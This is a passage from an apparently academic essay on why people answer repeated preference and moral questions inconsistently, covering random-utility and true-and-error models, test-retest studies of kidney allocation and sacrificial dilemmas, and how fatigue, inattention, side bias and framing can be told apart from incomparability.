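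The model also assumes that true preferences stay fixed within a session. Birnbaum reports that in simulations where they changed within sessions, the statistical tests correctly rejected the model. But a rater who cannot rank the patients might draw a new weight independently for each question and name A 70 percent of the time. These answers would have the same distribution as those of a rater with a fixed preference for A and an error rate of 0.3. No number of repeats can distinguish the two raters, and the model will classify both as preferring A.

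### Chance-corrected agreement

Many studies summarise repeats with kappa, which adjusts for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe).

Po is the observed share of matching answers, and Pe is the share that would match if the answers were independent with the same overall proportions. For the 30–10–10–50 data, Po is 0.80 and Pe is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, so kappa is 0.58.

When one rater judges one pair in many sessions, kappa reflects how much their true preference varies between sessions, so a low kappa does not always mean that the rater is unreliable. A rater who prefers B in every session and makes errors 10 percent of the time will give the same answer in two sessions 82 percent of the time. The agreement expected by chance (Pe) is also 0.82, so kappa is zero even though the preference never changed.

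When many raters each judge one pair twice, kappa is V/[m(1 − m)], so it is high if raters disagree with one another but each tends to repeat the same choice. Kappa would be 0.60 for the thousand people of whom 200 switched. If nearly everyone preferred the same patient, kappa could be close to zero even with very little switching. Reporting the switching rate alongside kappa helps readers avoid mistaking agreement between people for inconsistency within them.

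### Repeated choices without feedback

If people discover their preferences as they answer, some early switching will disappear without any new information. *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis* (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2025) tested this learning hypothesis, and whether the switching could reflect indifference, with 308 people in the UK and Germany.

The participants chose among lotteries with prizes of up to 24 pounds or euros. Nine of the 15 menus were pairs, and the other six had three or four lotteries. Each menu appeared five times. The first and last 15 questions came in the same order for everyone, and the 45 in between came in a random order. Participants received no feedback, and at the end one of their 75 choices determined their payment. They could also answer "I'm not choosing now", but if that question determined their payment, they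 had to choose then and pay a fee of 0.50.

The share of participants whose choices fit a complete and transitive ranking without ties rose from 34 percent in the first round to 57.5 percent in the last. The share who violated transitivity fell from 25 to 12 percent, and the average response time fell from 20.7 to 8.1 seconds. When participants had chosen different lotteries from the same pair in the first and last rounds, the experimenters asked which they now preferred. They named their last choice 71 percent of the time and their first choice 25.5 percent of the time. Neither independent errors around a fixed preference nor repeated coin tosses by someone who was indifferent would have favoured one choice over the other.

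Learning is one explanation for these results, but participants might also have remembered their recent answers or settled on a rule for difficult pairs. Dohmen and Gerasimou describe the change as convergence in a later revision, *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024, revised 2025). Earlier evidence is mixed. They report that Birnbaum and Schmidt found fewer inconsistencies with repetition, while van de Kuilen and Wakker found convergence to expected utility only when participants saw the outcomes of their choices.

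To test the indifference hypothesis, Dohmen and Gerasimou merged each person's five answers to a menu. Someone who chose A three times and B twice counted as finding both acceptable. They then checked whether the merged choices fit a complete and transitive ranking that allowed ties. Eighty participants, or 26 percent, passed this test for all 15 menus, and 46 of them did so only because of the ties. So indifference can account for all of some participants' switching, but most participants did not fit the hypothesis.

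The merging rule tends to overcount indifference, because a single slip turns a strict preference into a tie. For a rater with an error rate of 10 percent, this happens on 41 percent of pairs. Davidson and Marschak warned in 1959 that reading every inconsistency as indifference would probably make indifference "all-pervasive". The larger menus provide some protection against mistaking random clicking for indifference. Someone who clicked at random would choose both lotteries at least once in all nine pairs 56 percent of the time, and so would pass as indifferent on the pairs alone, but would choose every lottery at least once in all 15 menus less than 1 percent of the time.

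Random utility and a ranking with ties can explain many of the same participants' choices. Of the 68 participants who met the experiment's two conditions for random utility, 65 were also among the 80 who fit a ranking with ties. Dohmen and Gerasimou tried to separate the two explanations by response time, and estimated that random utility might better describe about 35 percent of those who fit both. This division is speculative because the cut-off came from the median of only 15 people.

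The number of refusals to choose stayed between 95 and 100 in every round. Dohmen and Gerasimou interpret this as possible support for what Amartya Sen called assertive incompleteness, the claim that a pair cannot be ranked even with more thought. One pair accounted for 192 refusals, and 20 people refused to choose from it all five times.

A second pair weakens that interpretation. One of its options gave a 30 percent chance of 10 and a 45 percent chance of 20, and the other gave a 40 percent chance of 9 and a 35 percent chance of 24. The pair with 192 refusals had the same prizes at half the chances. In Aumann's model, halving the chances halves the difference in expected utility under every utility function, so a person who cannot rank one pair cannot rank the other. Yet the second pair drew only 59 refusals, and only two people refused it every time. The awkward probabilities and lower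 stakes of the halved version probably explain much of the difference.

### The same switching rate from different causes

Suppose a rater sees the same two kidney patients twice in each of many sessions. The table gives the expected switching rates for six kinds of rater. Only the rater with the 10 percent error rate makes errors.

| What the rater has and does | Within a session | Between sessions |
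| --- | --- | --- |
| Prefers A, with 10 percent error | 18% | 18% |
| Truly prefers A in a random half of sessions, B in the rest | 0% | 50% |
| Is indifferent and tosses a coin each time | 50% | 50% |
| Cannot rank them and tosses a coin each time | 50% | 50% |
| Cannot rank them and draws a weight once per session, with even odds | 0% | 50% |
| Cannot rank them and uses a fixed tie-breaker | 0% | 0% |

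A rater who is indifferent and a rater who finds the patients incomparable give the same pattern of answers if both choose at random, so distinguishing them requires another kind of question, such as a small-improvement test. A rater who cannot rank the patients but chooses a weight for each session looks like someone whose preference changes from session to session.

Someone who uses a fixed tie-breaker, such as always naming the patient with more dependents, will give the same answer even when the sides are swapped and the questions are asked weeks apart, so fitting the true-and-error model will show a preference for that patient with no error.

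One student in Birnbaum's 2021 experiment shows that perfectly stable answers need not come from a ranking. In the first 21 sessions, this student gave matching answers to between 7 and 11 of the 12 repeated questions. In the last eight sessions, all 12 matched, but the choices formed cycles. In one set, each gamble had three equally likely prizes. The student chose a gamble paying $15, $15 or $3 over a certain $10, the certain $10 over a gamble paying $27, $5 or $5, and the $27 gamble over the first gamble. Someone who always took the option more likely to pay the larger prize would give these answers every time.

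## Test–retest studies of moral choices over days and weeks

Birnbaum's students finished all 30 sessions in two hours, whereas two studies of kidney allocation spread the repeated questions over days, which gave people time to forget their earlier answers and to change their minds. Both measure response stability. Instability is the share of a person's answers to a repeated question that differ from their most frequent answer.

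### Ten sessions with the same patients

Boerstler and colleagues asked people about the same pairs of patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order of presentation. The patient descriptions were simple in Study One and more complicated in Study Two. Each study included uncontroversial pairs, on which people largely agreed, and controversial ones.

In Study Two, stability was about 99 percent on the uncontroversial pairs and 86 to 88 percent on the controversial ones. Across both studies, instability on controversial pairs averaged 10 to 18 percent, plus or minus 14 to 15 points.

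Someone who tossed a coin for each of ten answers would have an expected instability of 38 percent. An average of 13 percent could therefore mean that about a third of people tossed coins while the rest always gave the same answer, or that everyone gave their less usual answer 13 percent of the time. The standard deviation across people would be about 19 points in the first case and about 11 in the second. If the reported 14 to 15 points is that standard deviation, the population falls between these two cases, with raters ranging from very steady to very unsteady.

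General carelessness can't explain much of the instability on the controversial pairs. A person who answers some questions by clicking at random will get half of those wrong, so 1 percent instability on the easy pairs allows for random clicks on at most about 2 percent of questions. That rate would add at most one percentage point of instability to the controversial pairs.

Boerstler and colleagues found that unstable answers were slower than stable ones, and that dropping the fast answers did not raise stability. These results make it less likely that people gave up on the hard pairs in particular, since someone who had given up would probably have answered quickly.

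### Six pairs with different amounts of conflict

Keswani and colleagues ran a larger study with a similar design. They invited people to five sessions of about 22 minutes each, spaced about 45 hours apart on average. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and 132 completed all five. The people who dropped out or failed the attention checks were probably less consistent than those who stayed, so the results may understate how inconsistent people are in general.

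Each session had 60 pairs of patients described by eight features: child dependents, life-years gained, alcohol use, violent crimes, obesity, working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list, and the risk of rejecting the kidney. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the sides and the order of the features randomized. Each participant therefore judged each of these six pairs six to ten times.

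Keswani and colleagues designed the six pairs to differ in how much the features conflicted. In two pairs, seven features were meant to favour one patient and one the other. In two more, two features favoured each patient and four were equal. In the last two, four features were meant to favour each patient. The feature values they list don't quite match this plan. One of the seven-to-one pairs looks more like six to two, and one of the four-to-four pairs looks like five to three.

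In one pair, four features favor each patient. The first has waited longer (nine years versus seven), could work more hours a week (40 versus 30), has fewer violent crimes (none versus two), and is of normal weight rather than underweight. The second has more dependents (four versus two), would gain more years of life (15 versus 10), doesn't drink, and has a slightly lower risk of rejection.

Average instability ranged from 6 to 20 percent and was lower on the two lopsided pairs than on the other four. Even the highest figure is well below the 34 to 38 percent that coin tossing would produce with six to ten answers.

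Keswani and colleagues then looked for characteristics of the pairs and the people that predicted stability. Leaving out the terms for individual participants and pairs, their regression was

stability = 0.967 − 0.043 × difficulty − 0.117 × entropy − 0.081 × response time.

Difficulty is the negative of the gap between the two patients' scores, measured in log-odds. The scores use weights estimated from the respondent's answers to the non-repeated pairs. Stability is 4.3 points higher for each additional unit of gap.

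Entropy measures how evenly a person's decisions depend on the eight features. It is zero for someone who uses only one feature and 2.08 for someone who uses all eight equally. Going from two equally important features to four lowers the predicted stability by 8 points. Response time is scaled from 0 to 1 within each person. Slower answers are associated with slightly lower stability.

### Does conflict add anything to closeness?

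Keswani and colleagues conclude from these associations that instability is not just random noise, because it is related to how people reach their decisions. The association with difficulty does not support this conclusion, because random utility models also predict it. In these models, noise of a constant size is enough to make choices between closely valued options unstable.

The difference between lopsided and conflicted pairs has the same explanation. A patient who is ahead on seven of eight features will usually have a larger overall lead than one who is ahead on four, so pairs with more conflict tend to be closer.

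To test whether conflict matters separately from closeness, an analyst would have to compare pairs with the same overall gap. Suppose that for one rater, A is ahead by 1 on life-years and behind by 0.5 on waiting time. In another pair, A is ahead by 4 on life-years and behind by 3.5 on waiting time. The overall gap is 0.5 in both pairs, so Bradley–Terry predicts that the rater will choose A 62 percent of the time in both. If the rater changed their choice between sessions much more often on the second pair, closeness could not explain the difference, but the size of the opposing considerations might.

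Neither kidney study reports this comparison. The closest result is from the regression by Keswani and colleagues, which includes a term for the remaining differences between the six repeated pairs after accounting for difficulty, entropy and response time. The term's estimate was not significantly different from zero, which is some evidence against a large separate effect of conflict. But six pairs are too few for much confidence, and two of them don't have the intended number of conflicts.

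Excess instability at a matched gap would be evidence of incomparability, but not proof. A rater with a complete ranking would also waver more on the second pair if their errors were larger when judging large differences.

The result for entropy looks more promising, since people who rely on more features face more conflicts between them. But noisy answers could also cause high entropy, because a model fitted to random answers tends to give small, arbitrary weights to all eight features. Some people who seem to weigh many considerations may therefore just be answering noisily.

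The regression also suggests that people were steadier on the closest pairs than Bradley–Terry allows. For someone who uses four features equally and answers quickly, it predicts about 80 percent stability at a score gap of zero, while random answers would be expected to give only 62 to 66 percent. Part of the difference may come from fitting a straight line to a curved relationship, or from errors in the weights that make clear pairs look close. But some people may also have used a fixed tie-breaker that the score does not capture.

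### Models fitted to each session

A person may answer six repeated pairs the same way each time but change how they judge other patients. To look for such changes, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate logistic model to each person's 60 answers in each session. They applied two of these models to 10,000 random pairs of patients and counted how often the predictions matched. Model stability is this rate of agreement, corrected for chance as in kappa.

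Two models can disagree even if the person never changes, because 60 answers are not enough to determine eight weights exactly. Suppose a person always follows one rule, and each fitted model matches that rule on 92 percent of new pairs. If the two models' errors are independent, the models will agree 85 percent of the time. If their predictions are also evenly divided between the two sides, model stability is only about 0.71.

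Boerstler and colleagues used a simulated participant who applies a fixed rule throughout as a baseline. Any differences between models fitted to this participant's sessions come from the fitting, so only a larger difference is evidence that a real person has changed. Keswani and colleagues report no such baseline, so the absolute level of their model stability is hard to interpret.

The trend over time is more informative, because fitting errors shouldn't depend on how many days separate two sessions. Model stability was lower for sessions that were further apart, but the correlation was only −0.12 and was calculated from all participants' sessions together. If less careful people also waited longer between sessions, the correlation could arise without anyone changing their rule.

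Keswani and colleagues divided their participants at the median of each kind of stability, which gave four groups.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Fitted models | People | Trend across sessions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| stable | stable | 147 | relied on fewer features |
| stable | unstable | 49 | relied on fewer features |
| unstable | stable | 55 | little change in entropy |
| unstable | unstable | 153 | large cumulative change in weights |

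The two measures were strongly correlated (0.65). They share some data, since 12 of the 60 answers used for each model are answers to the repeated pairs, and noisy answering will lower both measures.

For the last group, Keswani and colleagues report a correlation of 0.74 between the session number and the total change in feature importance. The measure is a running total of squared changes, so it can never go down, and errors in fitting would make it rise from session to session even for someone whose values were constant. The correlation is therefore not strong evidence of changing values.

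The 55 people with unstable answers but stable models are the most interesting for studying incomparability. A rater who cannot rank the patients and draws new weights for every question would fall into this group, because each session's model would recover roughly the average weights. A rater with fixed weights and ordinary random error would also fall into it, so membership in the group does not separate incomparability from noise.

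If a rater instead drew new weights once per session, the answers to a pair would agree within sessions and differ between them. Each of the six pairs appears twice per session, so the study's data could reveal this pattern. But Keswani and colleagues pool all the answers to a pair, so their results cannot distinguish such a rater from one who wavers within a session. Researchers could apply the true-and-error model, or Birnbaum and Wan's model of drifting preferences, to the same data.

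### Sacrificial dilemmas a week apart

In a sacrificial dilemma, someone can save several people by causing the death of another. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave six of these dilemmas to 288 people twice, six to eight days apart. After about another week, 241 of them answered a third time. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", with "neither" in the middle. The experimenters changed the characters' names between the first two sessions to make the stories harder to recognise.

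Between the first two waves, an average of 14 percent of participants crossed the midpoint of the scale on a given dilemma. The rate ranged from 8 percent for the Transplant dilemma to 20 percent for the Gas dilemma. Between the second and third waves, the average was 12 percent.

The reversals averaged 3.6 points, and the smallest possible reversal is two, so these were not just small movements by people who were nearly neutral. Someone torn between two strong principles might change their answer this much if a different principle seemed more important each week, but so might someone who misread the scale. Transplant had the fewest reversals but the largest on average, at 4.6 points, which seems easier to explain by occasional slips than by a finely balanced judgment.

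Between the first two waves, 46 percent of participants never reversed, 33 percent reversed on one dilemma and 16 percent on two. If everyone had an independent 14 percent chance of reversing on each dilemma, these figures would be 40, 40 and 16 percent. The reversals were therefore spread widely across participants rather than concentrated in a few unreliable ones.

If instability came mainly from conflict between principles, judgments about these dilemmas should be less stable than agreement with general moral statements, which don't set principles against each other so directly. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, compared the dilemmas with items from two morality questionnaires and found similar stability on three measures. This counts against conflict as the main source, although general statements may be unstable for other reasons, such as vagueness.

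### Reasons for changing an answer

People may change their answer because they thought of a new argument or discussed the dilemma with a friend, not because they made a mistake. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested in three ways whether such reasons explained the changes they observed.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong first asked whether the changes lasted. People who had reversed their judgment of a dilemma between the first two waves were more likely to reverse it again by the third (odds ratio 4.9). They take this as evidence against reasoned change, since someone persuaded by reasons should usually keep the new judgment.

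A simplified model shows what size of odds ratio to expect from noise. Suppose a person chooses between two answers, A and B, and gives A with a fixed probability p each time, independently. The chance of switching between the first two answers is 2p(1 − p). The chance of switching and then switching back (ABA or BAB) is p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Half of those who switch once will therefore switch back, whatever p is.

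With a switching rate of 14 percent, only about 8 percent of those who did not switch the first time would switch the second time. The odds ratio would be about 11, even if p varied between people. If every change were permanent, nobody would switch back, and the odds ratio would be 0.

The observed 4.9 lies between these values. It isn't strictly comparable with them, because the scale had a neutral point and the statistical model adjusted for differences between participants and between dilemmas. Still, a value of 4.9 would be unlikely if most of the changes were lasting, though some may have been.

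Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also tested whether reflective people changed their answers more often. Scores for open-minded thinking did not predict reversals. People who said they enjoyed thinking reversed slightly more often, and people who scored higher on a cognitive reflection test reversed slightly less often. The enjoyment scale had poor internal consistency, so its result in particular deserves little weight.

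The third test used the participants' own reports. Sixteen percent said they had changed their mind about at least one dilemma after thinking about or discussing it. These people accounted for 19 percent of the reversals between the first two waves, slightly more than their share of the sample. Either few reversals came from reflection, or people are poor at reporting when reflection has changed their answers.

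### Moral change and noise over time

Response stability does not depend on the order of the answers, so a rater who changed their mind once can have the same stability as one who wavered throughout. The first rater may have reached a new view that should replace the old one.

A change of view should make a person's answers harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a neural-network version of Bradley–Terry on 80 percent of each person's answers and tested it on the rest. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. Noise alone could explain this gap. If a rater randomly picks A 80 percent of the time, even a perfect model will get a fifth of the answers wrong.

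Keswani and colleagues also trained models on one session and used them to predict the answers in later ones. For the people unstable on both measures, errors increased significantly with the number of questions since training in three of the four training sessions. Random noise at a constant rate would not produce this increase. These people's weights may have changed, or their later answers may have become noisier as they grew tired of the task. Predicting backwards from the last session would help to distinguish these explanations, because the model would do worst on the earliest answers if the weights had changed, but better on early answers than on later ones if the later answers were only noisier.

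The direction of change also matters, because random error around a fixed view would not consistently shift judgments one way. PsyPost's *reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes research by Nyx Ng, Dillon Luke and Bertram Gawronski in which thinking about reasons made people's judgments more sensitive to moral norms.

But a consistent direction doesn't prove that a change is legitimate. In the kidney study, the participants with stable answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that these participants might have been forming a clearer view of what mattered, or saving effort because they were tired. An AI system meant to follow their values should use the later answers if their view had become clearer, and the earlier ones if they were tired.

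Some methods treat every inconsistency as error, which rules out other explanations by assumption. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) extends the Bradley–Terry model with a probability, specific to each comparison, that the label was flipped, so that training can allow for unreliable labels. This makes sense if the rater recorded the opposite of their preference, but if they had changed their mind or could not rank the options, there would be no error to correct.

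Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that unstable judgments are poor evidence for moral theories, because two incompatible judgments about the same act in the same circumstances cannot both be correct. This argument applies when each answer expresses a real judgment. But a person forced to choose between two patients may name A on Monday and B on Friday without contradicting themselves, if they believe on both days that neither patient has the stronger claim.

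Keswani and colleagues asked participants who finished all five sessions how they had decided in difficult cases. They did not show participants their conflicting answers and ask which they stood by. If asked, someone who had changed their mind would probably defend the later answer, and someone who had made a mistake would disown one of the two. A rater who was indifferent or unable to rank the patients could reasonably stand by both.

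## Separating fatigue, inattention and framing

Raters may give inconsistent answers on a hard pair because they are tired or careless, favour whichever patient is on the left, or cannot rank the two patients. These raters differ in how they answer easy pairs and pairs with the sides swapped, and in how long they take to answer.

### Fatigue as a falling scale

In a random-utility model, a tired rater makes larger errors, so the same difference in value has less influence on the answer. Analysts write this as

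P(A over B at question t) = F(λt × (uA − uB)),

where F is the logistic or normal curve and λt is a scale parameter that can change from question to question. If λ starts at 1, a later value below 1 means more error and suggests fatigue. A value above 1 suggests learning. With the logistic curve, halving λ halves the log-odds.

| Chance of choosing A at λ = 1 | At λ = 1/2 | At λ = 1/4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
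| 95% | 81% | 68% |
| 75% | 63% | 57% |
| 60% | 55% | 53% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

Fatigue changes choices most visibly on easy pairs and not at all on an evenly split pair. If a rater splits evenly on one pair throughout a session but still gets the easy pairs right at the end, fatigue is a poor explanation for the split. For fatigue to turn a 95 percent preference into a 55 percent one, λ would have to fall to about 7 percent of its starting value, and choices on the easy pairs would then be close to evenly split too.

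Experimenters therefore need easy pairs throughout the session, not just at the start. A handful of these pairs can reveal fatigue in a group but not in one person. If λ has halved, a rater who normally answers each easy pair correctly 95 percent of the time will still answer five without a mistake 36 percent of the time. Among 100 such raters, though, the expected number of mistakes on those five pairs rises from 25 to 93.

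### Fatigue and learning in long surveys

Most of the evidence comes from stated-choice surveys, in which people choose between hypothetical options such as a slow free road and a fast toll road. Bradley and Daly reported in 1994 that scale fell significantly over a survey of up to 16 choices between two options, and researchers have cited this result ever since as a reason to keep surveys short.

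Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012), in *Not bored yet*, checked five transport surveys with 8 to 16 choices per person. Each person saw the questions in a random order, so the effect of harder questions coming last could not be mistaken for fatigue. None of the surveys showed a consistent fall in scale. In one of three samples from Atlanta, the scale was the same at the eighth choice as at the first. In another, it rose from 1 to 1.23, enough to raise a choice probability from 75 to 79 percent. Among Sydney commuters it reached 1.34 at the sixteenth choice, although this was not quite significantly different from 1.

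Among 1,725 Danish non-commuters, the estimated scale fell from 1 to 0.35 between the first and second questions, then stayed between 0.55 and 0.84. Hess and colleagues traced the drop to a tendency to choose the left-hand option on the first question, which was so strong that travel time had no significant effect on the answers. Choosing the left-hand option is predictable, so the model estimated low error and therefore a high scale for that question. People had barely considered the trade-off in the first question, but an analyst who looked only at the scale would have concluded that they answered it carefully and then lost interest.

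*Learning and Fatigue in Real Discrete Choice Experiments* (Jiang, Penn and Hu, 2025) found no significant learning or fatigue in three sets of repeated choices between two options, whether the choices were real or hypothetical. Longer surveys may be different. The primer *Discrete choice experiments* cites some evidence that errors and dropout increase as the number of questions approaches or exceeds 20, and that errors may also be higher in the first few questions.

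These results are only partly reassuring for tests of incomparability. The kidney sessions of Keswani and colleagues had 60 pairs each, far more than any of the transport surveys. Hess and colleagues also suggest a reason why Bradley and Daly found fatigue when others did not. Bradley and Daly's survey kept drawing pairs from the same nine options until it could infer a person's full ranking, so people may have become bored. Studies that repeat pairs on purpose risk boring people in the same way.

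The analysis can also produce a falling estimate of scale. Suppose every rater chooses A 80 percent of the time early in a session, but by the end 70 percent of raters always choose A and the other 30 percent always choose B. A's share has fallen from 80 to 70 percent, so a model that gives everyone the same utilities will estimate that λ has dropped to 0.61, although every rater has become perfectly consistent. Gajderowicz and Grotkowska, in *Polarization of Tastes*, similarly warn that growing differences between people need not mean that individuals have become inconsistent. Czajkowski, Giergiczny and Greene (2012), in *Learning and Fatigue Effects Revisited*, studied how people value changes in the protection of Polish forests. They found that allowing for differences in people's preferences and error levels changed the apparent size of learning and fatigue effects, especially when the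 analysis used too few choices per person.

Pure fatigue also shrinks every weight in the same proportion, which analysts can check. In *Balancing the rota*, a survey of nurses' preferences for shift patterns, aversion to losing whole weekends grew over 12 questions while preferences about pay and night work stayed fairly stable. A falling λ alone cannot produce that pattern. The researchers considered sharpening preferences, fatigue and strategic answering as possible explanations, and concluded that their design could not separate them.

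### Random clicks and dominated options

Inattention does not have to reduce λ. A rater may answer most questions with care and click at random on the rest. If ℓ is the share of random clicks,

P(A over B) = (1 − ℓ) × F(uA − uB) + ℓ/2.

If a rater clicks at random on about 30 percent of questions (ℓ ≈ 0.3), a pair on which they would otherwise choose the better patient 95 percent of the time falls to 81 percent, the same as when fatigue halves λ. On an extremely easy pair, where an attentive rater would choose the better patient 99.9 percent of the time, halving λ lowers this only to 97 percent, but random clicks lower it to 85 percent. A session that contains both moderately easy and extremely easy pairs can therefore distinguish a rater who is making larger errors from one who has stopped reading some of the questions.

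The best extremely easy pairs contain a dominated option, which is no better than the other on any feature and worse on at least one. For example, Patient A would gain 20 years of life and has waited 7 years, while Patient B would gain 10 and has waited 3, and they are otherwise identical. A has the stronger claim however much a year of waiting counts. A rater who cannot rank patients with conflicting claims can still rank these two, so choosing B is evidence of carelessness, not incomparability. But the experimenter has to be sure which direction counts as better on each feature. Raters may disagree, for instance, about whether being able to work longer hours should strengthen a patient's claim at all.

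Dominated pairs work as attention checks, which identify raters who are not reading the questions. One such pair is a weak check because a random clicker passes it half the time. If a session has five, excluding anyone who misses two or more catches 81 percent of random clickers. Among attentive raters who make independent slips on 2 percent of easy questions, the same rule wrongly excludes only about 0.4 percent.

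Checks for inattention should not include the hard pairs under study. Excluding people who answer those pairs inconsistently would remove anyone who chooses at random between patients they cannot rank, and incomparability would then look rare in the remaining sample.

### What response times can show

Psychologists often explain the timing of a choice with a drift-diffusion model. The rater accumulates noisy evidence until the total reaches a threshold, +a for choosing A or −a for choosing B. The evidence moves towards A at an average rate v, which is proportional to the gap in value, and σ measures the noise. The model then gives

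log-odds of choosing A = 2av/σ²

mean decision time = (a/v) × (2P − 1), or a²/σ² when v is zero,

where P is the probability of choosing A. With a and σ both equal to 1, a 95 percent pair takes 0.61 units of time and an evenly split pair takes 1, or 64 percent longer. Someone who clicks at random also splits their answers evenly, but quickly. Fast, unstable answers therefore point to inattention, while slow, unstable answers suggest a rater who was trying. In the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, the unstable answers were the slow ones.

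Response times can also distinguish two kinds of fatigue that both lower the scale parameter. A rater who wants to finish may lower the threshold a. Halving it reduces accuracy on the 95 percent pair to 81 percent and cuts the decision time by 65 percent. A rater who keeps the same threshold but concentrates less may take in evidence at half the rate. Accuracy on that pair also falls to 81 percent, but the decision takes 39 percent longer than before the fatigue.

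Slow answers don't show whether a pair is close or conflicted. Suppose two pairs have no overall gap, but the opposing considerations are small in one and large in the other. If the rater's attention jumps between the large considerations, the evidence will be noisier. Doubling σ with the threshold fixed would cut the mean decision time to a quarter. But people may also be more cautious when a lot seems to be at stake on both sides, which would raise the threshold. If the threshold doubles too, the mean time is the same as for the close pair, and both pairs still split evenly. Answers to the conflicted pair would be faster if the threshold rose less than this, and slower if it rose more.

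Practice also makes people faster. In the lottery experiment by Dohmen and Gerasimou, response times fell by more than half while choices became more consistent, so a fast answer late in a session does not by itself indicate carelessness. Comparing answers given by the same person at the same point in a session avoids most of this problem.

### Side and order as constants

A preference for the left-hand position shifts the log-odds by a constant, b. The log-odds of choosing A are uA − uB + b when A is on the left and uA − uB − b when A is on the right. Their average is the gap between A and B, uA − uB, and half their difference is b. Suppose a rater chooses A 70 percent of the time on the left and 45 percent on the right. The gap is then 0.32, so the rater would choose A 58 percent of the time without any side preference. The value of b is 0.52, so in an evenly matched pair the rater would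 choose the left-hand option 63 percent of the time.

Randomizing the sides is standard practice. *Danish value sets for the EORTC QLU-C10D utility instrument*, for example, reports a survey on quality of life with different health problems that asked each participant 16 of 960 questions and randomized which option came first. But randomization does not remove the effect of a side preference. If the true gap is 1 and b is 2, the rater chooses A 95 percent of the time when it is on the left and 27 percent when it is on the right. An analyst who ignores the side sees an average of 61 percent, while a rater without the side preference would choose A 73 percent of the time. The estimated gap is less than half its true size, and the rater looks much noisier than they are. *Beyond Randomization*, by Mao, Kessels and Mee, uses a survey about product packaging to show that ignoring the order of the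 options can severely bias the estimates. Including constants for presentation order in the model corrects for this.

The same approach works for the wording of the question and for the order of the features:

log-odds of A = λt × (uA − uB) + b·s + f·z + o·r.

Here s is +1 if A is on the left and −1 if A is on the right. Similarly, z records whether the wording favours A (+1) or B (−1), and r whether the list begins with a feature that favours A (+1) or B (−1). Crossing the three factors gives eight versions of every pair. If each version appears equally often, the analyst cannot mistake a side preference for a wording effect. For one rater answering n questions about close pairs, the standard error of each constant is about 2/√n, or 0.26 with 60 questions. The side preference of 0.52 in the example would be about two standard errors from zero, so the analyst could barely detect it in a single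 session.

Feature order may matter less than side. Rudolph, Freitag and Thurner (2024), in *Ordering Effects versus Cognitive Burden*, report that feature order is probably of little relevance in surveys of this type, at least on the subject they studied. The constants may also change during a session, and Hess and colleagues found that they generally became less important as people went on. In *Order effects in choice are selectively modulated by cognitive load*, people chose their favourite pieces from sequences of art, and natural fatigue appeared to weaken the advantage of the pieces shown first. An analyst who assumes a fixed b could mistake its decline for a change in λ.

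### The size of framing effects on moral judgments

A framing effect occurs when two descriptions of the same options lead to different choices. In the best-known example, from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent of respondents chose the certain option when the outcomes were described as lives saved, but only 22 percent did when they were described as deaths, a shift of 2.2 in log-odds.

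Most framing effects are smaller. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments (49,564 participants) and included only scenarios in which the positive and negative descriptions had the same expected value. In experiments that showed each description to different people, the average standardized difference was 0.50. Correcting for publication bias reduced it to 0.22. Multiplying by π/√3, a common conversion, gives shifts of 0.91 and 0.40 in log-odds. If an option would otherwise receive half of the choices, the larger shift means 61 percent choose it under one description and 39 percent under the other, and the smaller shift means 55 and 45 percent.

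Thinking for longer does not reliably remove the effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They asked half the participants to consider other ways of describing each case and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. This did not reduce framing or order effects. Neither the philosophers nor people who said they already had a stable opinion on the issue were less susceptible than other participants. Fifteen seconds is a short time for reflection, but the result suggests that carelessness is not the main cause.

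Group averages can hide how individuals respond. Suppose half the raters have a gap of +3, the other half have a gap of −3, and a change of wording shifts everyone's log-odds by 1. The group's choices will move only from 48 to 52 percent, which looks like a log-odds shift of 0.19. An analyst comparing pairs could then conclude that framing hardly matters on a pair that firmly divides people, even though it affects each person as much as on any other pair. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that showing each description to different people cannot by itself reveal how widespread these effects are. Only 19 of the 109 articles that McDonald and colleagues reviewed contributed results from people who saw both descriptions.

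### Frame effects that grow with conflict

If wording adds a constant to a rater's log-odds, it shifts every pair equally in log-odds but not in percentage points. A shift of 1 in log-odds moves an evenly matched pair from 38 to 62 percent, but a 95 percent pair only from 92 to 97 percent. In percentage points, close pairs will therefore always seem more sensitive to wording, even if the rater's ranking is complete. A larger shift for some pairs is informative about incomparability only if it remains in log-odds when they are compared with pairs that have the same overall gap.

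Wording might instead change the weights. The rater in the earlier example can defend any w from 2 to 8 life-years per year of waiting. An introduction that stresses the long wait for a kidney leads this rater to use 6, and one that stresses medical benefit leads them to use 4. We can compare two pairs that would both be tied at a weight of 5.

| | Patient A | Patient B | A's lead at w = 4 | A's lead at w = 6 |
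| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small conflict | gains 15 years, waited 4 | gains 20 years, waited 3 | −1 | +1 |
| Large conflict | gains 5 years, waited 7 | gains 25 years, waited 3 | −4 | +4 |

Changing the introduction moves A's lead by 2 life-years in the first pair and by 8 in the second. A constant would move both by the same amount. Pair-specific noise is a poor alternative explanation, because conflicted pairs are probably noisier, and more noise would make the shift in log-odds smaller.

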